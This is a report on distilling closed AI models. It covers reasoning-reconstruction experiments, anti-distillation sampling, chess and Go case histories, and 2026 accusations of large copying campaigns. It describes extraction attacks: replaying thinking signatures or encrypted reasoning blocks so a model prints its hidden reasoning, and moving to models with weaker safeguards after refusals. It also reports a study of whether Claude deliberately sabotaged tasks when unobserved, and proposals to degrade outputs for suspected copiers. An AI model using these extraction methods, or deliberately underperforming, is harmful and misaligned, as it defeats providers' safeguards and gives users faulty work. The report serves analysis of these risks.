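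Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training on answers and summaries. But Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training, so reconstructed reasoning raised its score by about 10 points. Training directly on the summaries lowered scores sharply. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, Qwen fell from 28.9% to zero, which looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a loss of programming ability. Training on reconstructed reasoning avoided most of this decline, but it did not make either student better at programming.

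The row for R1's own traces weakens the case further. Anyone can collect them, and in three of the four columns they did at least as well as reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, so a rival would have gained very little by paying OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect their method to be most useful when a closed model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the rival can read. A follower copying a leader is in that situation, but the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini doesn't reproduce it very well.

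Another of their experiments comes closer, because it treated R1 as if it were closed and used only the weak model's traces to train the model that reconstructs the reasoning. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench after training on the reconstructed traces, compared with 28.3% before training and 43.7% with R1's real traces, so the reconstruction recovered about half of the benefit. Without summaries, the score was only 29.7%. Withholding the summaries too may therefore protect a provider quite well, as long as its rivals have no strong open model to learn from.

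Javaheri and colleagues tried their version on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had full traces for the Claude and GPT models. For these models, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full traces. The researchers avoided the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons, and all three companies approved publication.

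### Keeping the traces secret

Researchers recovered protected reasoning from closed models in 2026, and the providers changed their APIs to block the method, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

OpenAI has since published its own tests, in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning and adapted to its responses. They recovered the reasoning behind an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, OKDIARIO reports. The figures combine results from six attacking models. OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse such requests, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and restricted the reuse of hidden reasoning between conversations. Because the model and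 its safeguards changed together, the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

If each successful attempt yielded one full trace, a rival with a success rate of 54% would need about 1,850 attempts to collect 1,000 traces, the number Muennighoff and colleagues used to train *s1*. At 0.2%, it would need 500,000 attempts, and each one would give OpenAI another chance to notice. These rates apply only to the kinds of attack that OpenAI tried. A rival who finds a new kind may succeed much more often until OpenAI blocks it.

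Exact reasoning traces may also become less valuable. Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training at ByteDance, expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers and less in readable text, which would leave less for a student model to learn from. In a speech carried in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu gives this as one reason ByteDance does not distil rivals' models.

### Altering the text

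Customers may want to read a model's reasoning to check it, and a provider that shows the reasoning can still try to make it less useful for training a rival's model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the provider's model, the teacher, picks each token. The provider doesn't know the rival's student model, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would improve the stand-in at some task. It then makes helpful tokens less likely and harmful ones more likely.

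Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, write this kind of defence in a general form, which for a single token is

π′(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) · e^(−λv) / Z

where *v* is the estimated value of token *a* to the student, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their values to the student are 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.5, the new probabilities are 44%, 36% and 20%. The provider now releases the token that its model thought least likely twice as often, and honest customers receive it too.

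Allouah and colleagues measured how much both the student and the customer lost on GSM8K. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from their teacher, a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They weighted every trace equally for an ordinary student, but for an adapting student they gave more weight to the traces that seemed most useful for solving other problems, without querying the teacher again.

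| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student's accuracy | Adapting student's accuracy | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adapting student's by only 5. It also lowered the accuracy of the teacher, the provider's own model, by 5 points and nearly tripled the time customers waited. The tradeoff was slightly better on MATH, a harder set, where the teacher lost less than a point and the adapting student fell from about 15% to 13%, although generation took almost four times as long.

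Some of the released traces are so bad that a rival could spot them at a glance. In one, the model starts on a problem about a spaceship and then keeps repeating the word "raiding". Throwing out such traces helped the student, but much less than reweighting all the traces did. A real competitor could also choose its questions more carefully, ask for more answers or rewrite the traces, so Allouah and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on how much leaks.

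The third row of the table is their own defence. For each token, it multiplies the teacher's probability raised to the power 1 − γ by a weaker model's probability raised to the power γ, which favours tokens that are likely under both models. This needs much less computing than estimating how a student would learn. It also left the reasoning easier to follow, as rated from 1 to 5 by an AI judge that mostly agreed with a human rater on a sample of 30 traces. But it protects the teacher by making it more like a weaker model, and customers are paying for the teacher's advantage over such models.

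Further training undoes more of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. At the two milder strengths, students looked worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning they almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. They also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered text had still taught them something useful. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, essentially because the teacher had become very inaccurate. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss. The test used a student with only 0.5 billion parameters.

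Accuracy doesn't measure all the harm a defence can do to honest users either. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence also has to keep the reasoning fluent and usable. For example, a customer who reads a trace to check a tax calculation can't do so if the explanation is garbled, even if the total is correct.

Trace rewriting is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy by editing the reasoning after the model has produced it, which can leave the final answer unchanged. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), rewritten traces reduced a student model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens per trace had a limited effect, while a version that worked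 changed more than 100 on average in the GSM8K experiments. Allouah and colleagues found that the rewriting approach could make the traces considerably less readable.

If a student model could only guess, its developer would also notice, and could discard the data and get it elsewhere. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore tries to avoid detection by altering only a few steps on which the rest of the reasoning depends. The paper finds a trade-off between harming the student and staying hidden. Its method also fails on reasoning that doesn't contain the kinds of step it looks for.

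Rivals can try to clean up altered text by paraphrasing it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), whose method corrupts the style of the reasoning, reports that student models still did badly after a tool called DIPPER had reworded the traces, though it describes this as a legacy attack. Javaheri and colleagues expect such defences to be brittle, because rephrasing often removes subtle patterns in text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rival can also ignore the released reasoning and have a model write new reasoning from the answers, which the provider has good reason to keep correct.

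### Actions that have to work

When a model solves a mathematics problem, the provider can hide or spoil the reasoning without changing the answer. In a coding session on a user's machine, the provider cannot hide the tool actions, and changing them is hardly more practical. If the model should edit line 40, a version altered to mislead a student might edit line 41 and break the customer's program. Every customer therefore receives an intact record of searches, commands and repairs, and Allouah and colleagues count tool use and error correction among the behaviours a student can learn from. Javaheri and colleagues expect their results to extend to agents for the same reason, though they have not tested this.

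A model could in principle do worse work for customers it suspects of copying it. Anthropic has said it is developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation, according to *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk on a preliminary study by Xinya Du. Some users suspected that Claude was already sabotaging AI research, so Du gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks with different notes attached. On tasks that involved speeding up code for AI chips, its success rate was 92% with no note and 69% with a note saying that the code would train a new model and that nobody would review it.

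The gap narrowed in a larger repeat, and the fall was no longer statistically significant. Claude also found the right fix in all 81 runs of a debugging task, regardless of what was in the note. The study did not confirm deliberate sabotage, and because it involved no distillation, it can't show whether a student model would have learned less. A provider that degraded its work this way would have to identify copiers reliably, or it would give faulty code to ordinary programmers.

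Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in refusing requests in a narrow field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, declines cybersecurity questions, which keeps useful examples from rivals while affecting relatively few honest users. The provider protects the skill by not selling it. Refusing is much harder to justify for general mathematics or programming. There, a researcher who wants a proof and a rival collecting training data may send exactly the same request, and removing steps from the proof would hurt both.

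The researchers therefore recommend looking for patterns across many related requests. A provider can learn little about a customer's purpose from a single request for a proof, but might learn a good deal from 50,000 of them spread over a syllabus. Providers would have to recognise the pattern while the requests were still arriving, which is difficult when a rival splits them among many accounts in different places.

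## Case histories from games, protein folding and reasoning models

### A published recipe for chess

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in December 2017 that a program called AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so outsiders could not query it and had only a description of the method and ten sample games.

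The ten games contain fewer than 1,000 moves by AlphaZero, far too few for behavioural cloning. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions in total, drawn from 44 million games it played against itself.

The description of the method was much more useful. AlphaZero's network looks at a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly. The share of those visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p* because it takes account of what happens next. When the game ends with a result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training lowers

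(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the last term keeps them small. The middle term is the distillation loss, with the program's own search as the teacher. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20% and the search raises it to 50%. Training then pulls the network towards 50%, so the next search starts from a better guess and produces a better teacher. A follower with this recipe and enough computing power can therefore improve without seeing a single game by the leader.

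Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, used the recipe to start Leela Chess Zero. He adapted an open-source Go program that followed the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. DeepMind had generated its training games on 5,000 specialised chips, while Leela relied on volunteers' computers. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* notes that the program learned only by playing itself. By 26 April 2018, about two months into the project, its rating was about 2700 on good hardware, according to Albert Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*.

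The recipe had gaps, some of which DeepMind filled in December 2018 by publishing a full paper with pseudocode. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists what the project had missed or done differently. Leela's developers had kept fixed a number that balances exploring new moves against favouring good ones, whereas AlphaZero increased it as a search went on. They had already noticed that Leela's long searches tended to settle on one move and never switch. They had also added random moves throughout their training games, so Leela's opponents kept blundering and it learned to overrate drawn endgames. Even the full paper described AlphaZero's training that way, but the pseudocode added randomness only to the first 15 moves. An outsider could hardly have inferred either setting from AlphaZero's published games, since the first is internal to the search and the second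 applies only in training.

Leela was already close to the top by then. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) final that ended in February 2019, it lost to Stockfish by one point, 49½ to 50½. It won the next final, in May, by 53½ to 46½, with 14 wins to 7. In *The TCEC15 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler thought this result fairly reflected the two engines' strength.

That victory came 17 months after AlphaZero's announcement. Leela probably reached AlphaZero's 2017 level sooner than that, because it had to beat a better Stockfish than AlphaZero did. The Stockfish team estimates that its program gained about 80 Elo points a year between 2016 and 2021, enough to score about 61% against the version from a year earlier. Differences in hardware and time limits make it impossible to calculate the lag exactly.

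Other developers did try to copy behaviour. As a shortcut, Albert Silver's program Deus X learned first from high-quality games by other strong players, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. AllieStein, another program that learned from existing data, finished ahead of Leela in a TCEC division in September 2019. A follower could therefore also reach the top by imitation, though the games it learned from did not have to come from AlphaZero.

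In 2022 Leela's developers replaced the published AlphaZero design with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. AlphaZero's network passes information between neighbouring squares step by step, and Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) says this made Leela poor at recognising ideas that involve squares far apart. The best transformer is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than the best older network when both choose moves without searching, according to a passage Matovic quotes in *Lc0 Blog Post*. A player with that lead would be expected to score about 85% of the points in a match.

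The Go program KataGo has a similar history. Its developer, David Wu, described it in February 2019, 14 months after AlphaZero's announcement. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo beat two other open programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, after only 513 GPU days of training. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo uses AlphaZero's training procedure with Wu's own improvements. For instance, its network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board. The program doesn't use these predictions to choose moves, but training on them helps the network learn more from each game.

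### Stockfish learns from Leela

Stockfish has since learned from Leela by distillation in the ordinary sense. On 14 June 2021 it adopted a Stockfish-style network trained on Leela's data. The idea of training one came up during a search for an April Fools' joke, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021). Stockfish's developers had permission to use the data because it carries an open licence, as Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) explains.

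The student learns from Leela's evaluations of positions. A game record shows only the move a player chose, whereas an evaluation shows how good the position is, much as a teacher's probabilities contain more information than its single answer. Stockfish 14, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 2 July 2021, trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. Stockfish 18 had over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. If a closed provider charged a thousandth of a cent per evaluation, 100 billion of them would cost $1 million.

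Stockfish regained its lead over Leela before it had trained on any of Leela's data. It lost another final to Leela in April 2020, by 47½ to 52½, but won the next one later that year. The data may well have helped it stay ahead. Version 14 won four times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 13, but it also had a new network design and some search improvements, so the result can't show how much the data contributed.

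Stockfish now usually beats Leela, its teacher. By version 16, it reliably topped the major tournaments, and Leela was its opponent in most finals. Stockfish combines what it learned from Leela with a much faster search. In DeepMind's 2017 match, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. A small network that captures much of Leela's ability to evaluate positions is more useful in a program that can apply it to so many of them.

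### Learning to beat KataGo

An opponent can learn to beat a program without learning to play well. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to defeat KataGo. They could enter any position into KataGo's network and read its outputs, but they did not use its parameters. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies when searching ahead. The researchers trained the adversary only on its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

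Wu publishes KataGo's whole training history, so the researchers could train their adversary against weak early versions before moving on to stronger ones. This helped because an adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. Customers of a closed system lack this advantage.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, it won all 1,000 test games against this adversary.

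A second adversary, trained against KataGo with that rule, found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that made 4,096 search steps per move and was much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million steps per move, which could take over an hour on good home hardware.

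The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so a follower that regularly beats the leader in direct competition may still be far behind it at everything else.

Repairs have been only partly successful. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings, and the original attack soon almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, about half as much again as before, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 steps per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences:

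| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings, up to May 2024 | Adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 steps per move |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Adversary won 81% at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute |
| A transformer in place of the usual network | Ring attacks still worked |

More search helped the defenders and made the 81% attack less effective. The third result suggests that the weakness does not come from the type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against opponents like itself may never encounter certain positions. If they are right, a follower that uses the leader's published training method can inherit its faults without copying any of its moves.

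### What people learned from Go programs

The attack on KataGo also shows that an idea can work against other programs much better than a trained adversary does. The ring adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained on. But a Go expert on the research team learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous handicap. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps per move, and other people used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The expert needed far fewer games than a program would, because he could work out why the ring was a problem and adapt to each opponent.

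Human players have also improved by learning from strong programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate decades of professional players' moves. Players made better moves after AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, appeared in 2016, and they more often made previously unrecorded moves. These new moves also tended to be good, which suggests that players were doing more than memorising the programs' usual openings.

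These players had more than AlphaGo's published games to learn from. Once open programs were available, players could enter any position and compare several moves, and Wang and colleagues note that professionals use KataGo for analysis. This is closer to a customer's access than to watching matches, so the improvement can't be credited to observation alone.

### AlphaFold 2

Less information was public in the protein case than in the AlphaZero case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a prediction contest by a wide margin. DeepMind at first described the method only in outline, then published the full details and code the following July.

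Epoch AI reports that by then a small academic team had nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, within seven months of its release and despite limited public information. The best-known program of this kind, RoseTTAFold, came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington in June 2021, between six and seven months after AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind's predictions could have contributed very little as training data. The contest covered only about a hundred targets, while a public databank held well over 100,000 experimentally measured structures, so a rival had no reason to train on the predictions. Experts could, however, learn from the outline which kinds of design were worth trying, and Baker's group had decades of experience with the problem. Distillation is most tempting when no such supply of answers exists, as with long coding tasks, or when producing one is expensive.

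### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. The lag was less than two months counting from the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December. According to Epoch AI, several developers followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but it calls that estimate speculative.

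OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from customers. It published a few complete examples when it announced the model, but these, like AlphaZero's ten games, were too few to train on. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew which approach to pursue, though not the details.

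DeepSeek already had a suitable method. It had published a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt receives the value

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i* and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at that problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These values set how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, but no examples of a stronger model's reasoning.

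OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 and in its replies to the journal's referees. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and may have learned from them indirectly.

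The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek could have trained an earlier model on ordinary ChatGPT answers, deliberately or not, and still have developed R1's reasoning itself. The best evidence that it developed the reasoning itself is that reinforcement learning alone brought its large base model within 2 points of R1 on AIME 2024, and also worked, though much less well, on a Qwen model older than o1.

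None of this shows where the base model's other abilities came from. The referees could assess DeepSeek's methods and ask questions, but the accused company's own account can't settle whether it used an OpenAI model's outputs at some other stage. The short lag doesn't prove copying either. DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 existed, and might have produced something like R1 anyway, though later.

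### Knowing that it can be done

In all these cases except Stockfish's use of Leela's data, followers learned from the leader that the result was possible, and no defence against distillation can withhold that knowledge. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the belief that runners found it easier to run a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had done so in 1954. After one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into reproducing it.

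A rival's success mainly helps a follower by giving it good reason to keep going after early failures. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that some method within its reach will work and, if one exists, a 25% chance of finding it in each month of trying. After six months without success, the chance that such a method exists has dropped to about 4%, and the laboratory would probably give up. If a rival with similar resources has already succeeded, the laboratory can treat its six months of failure as bad luck and still expect to need another four months on average. A laboratory with fewer resources can't be so confident, because the rival's method may require more resources than it has.

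A competitor that knows something works must still find out how, and a hint can shorten the search. If a laboratory has ten candidate methods, exactly one of which works, and each takes a month to test, it will take 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. A public remark that narrows the list to two reduces this to 1.5 months. OpenAI's statement about reinforcement learning may have helped DeepSeek in this way, as the outline of AlphaFold 2 helped academics. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that knew a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, plus time to find out what works in practice.

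| Leader | Follower | Lag | Leader's outputs | Published methods | Follower's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Leela wins the TCEC final, May 2019 | 17 months | Ten chess games, negligible as training data | Most of the recipe, then pseudocode | Adapted Go code, volunteers' computers |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | KataGo, February 2019 | 14 months | Negligible | The same recipe | More efficient training |
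| Leela | Stockfish adopts a network trained on its data, June 2021 | None, since Stockfish was already ahead | Billions of evaluations, used with permission | Open code on both sides | Fast search, its own evaluations |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6 to 7 months | Little use as training data | An outline | Long experience with proteins |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Disputed | The general approach | GRPO, a large base model |

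The lags do not get shorter as the leader publishes more. Leela's developers had most of a working recipe and took 17 months, whereas DeepSeek had only the general approach and took four. Resources probably explain much of the difference, since Leela depended on volunteers and DeepSeek was a company with a large model ready to train. Leela also had to beat a champion that kept improving, while R1 only had to match the level o1 had already reached.

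We can't tell from these cases how often followers succeed, because those that fail rarely leave a full record. The cases also come from fields where results can be checked easily and reliably. A chess game has a winner, a predicted protein can be compared with a measured one, and a competition problem has a known answer, so a follower can find out on its own whether an idea works. Where checking is harder, as with a long piece of research or a large software project, a follower learns less from its own attempts and so has more reason to want the leader's outputs.

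## Developers' reports of copying from deployed models

### The reported campaigns

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused competitors of collecting outputs from their models on a large scale. Much of the traffic involved coding and long tasks with tools, where results are hard to check.

Google and OpenAI were the first to report copying, in February. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Defense One (2026) quotes a letter from OpenAI to members of a US House committee about evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports.

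Anthropic published the first detailed counts later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic then accused Alibaba, and CyberScoop gives the figures from that disclosure. Anthropic's fullest account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), names seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI published a broader note on 20 November.

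In the table, an exchange is roughly one request and the model's reply. Zhipu is the company known outside China as Z.ai.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Target skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Unnamed companies and researchers | – | Over 100,000 | – | – |
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies accused that day | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
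| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | (as above) | Coding agents, tool use |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Six weeks | 28.8 million | 25,000 | – |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
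| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning traces |
| September | Anthropic | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| September | Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Conversations and coding sessions |
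| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | July | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | 4,000, rising to 15,000 | Hidden reasoning |
| 20 November | OpenAI | DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot | During 2026 | – | Thousands to tens of thousands a week | Hidden reasoning |

Adding up the columns would count some traffic twice. Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba may cover some of the same weeks, and OpenAI's November note refers to its February and September disclosures. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

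The campaigns also differed in how many requests each user or account sent. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic was nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, about one every 100 seconds around the clock. In OpenAI's July case, each user sent about four requests that fitted the extraction pattern. A provider could find the first kind of traffic by its volume alone, but would have to recognise the purpose of the requests to find the second. OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 requests in its case succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

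### How rivals reportedly collected the outputs

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it mostly through proxy services, known as transfer stations. These services open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen credentials and resell the access. Anthropic reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

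Two of the companies allegedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days, returned the answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek looked for users of coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. The customers probably did not know their requests were being forwarded. One request exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

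Xiaomi reportedly answered its users with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude. The results could be more useful than ordinary transcripts of Claude's own work, because the sessions include situations that MiMo's mistakes led to, as DAgger requires. Anthropic says Xiaomi wanted the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not say whether Claude corrected individual steps.

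The companies used several methods to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Reasoning produced on request may differ from the hidden trace, but Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's experiments suggest that a student model can learn from a plausible reconstruction. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly targeted the hidden trace itself. With each answer, Claude returns a thinking signature, a reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the raw reasoning when the conversation continues. The two companies allegedly saved these signatures, opened new sessions and had Claude turn the signatures back into text.

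OpenAI described much the same trick in its September disclosure. Its customers' software holds the model's reasoning as an encrypted block and sends it back with each request. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). They didn't have to break the encryption, because the model could already read the contents. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI has since tied the reasoning in GPT-6.2 to the conversation that produced it, so the system discards reasoning that follows an altered message.

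One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the company reused the successful ones in a larger campaign. A low average success rate, such as the 0.2% that OpenAI measured for its newest model, is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques work, a competitor has 24 that it can use until the provider notices.

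Some of the traffic was for development work other than collecting outputs to train on. In one ten-day period, Zhipu had over 3 million exchanges with Claude, most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. It also had Claude grade answers, filter data and write practice tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used it to launch and monitor training runs. Engineers now commonly give this kind of work to coding models, and it would save a follower time even if it trained on none of the outputs.

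Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch suggests that MiniMax valued what was new in the model, since the old one was still available. A follower organised like this can start collecting data from a new leading model almost at once, although it still has to process the data, train on it and test the result.

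According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable 5, which restricts such requests. It gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's refusals therefore protect a skill from being copied only to the extent that competitors with similar models refuse too.

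A developer can also obtain a closed model's outputs without contacting its provider. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. These exchanges would have looked to Anthropic like ordinary programmers asking for help. Anthropic's counts may therefore miss much of the material that reached competitors, even if they also include traffic that had little to do with training.

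### Who was behind the traffic

A false name doesn't identify an account's user, so for its February report Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors on their platforms. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. It matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic has high confidence in these attributions.

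This is a reasonable way to identify an organisation, and several independent clues that point to one company are much stronger evidence than any single clue. But outsiders have no access to the request logs, so they can't examine the clues or tell how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to a company directly and how many only because they came from the same pool of accounts. The second method is less reliable when a pool serves several customers. If a tenth of the traffic in a pool came from somebody else, Alibaba's count would be too high by about 15 million exchanges, more than the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July.

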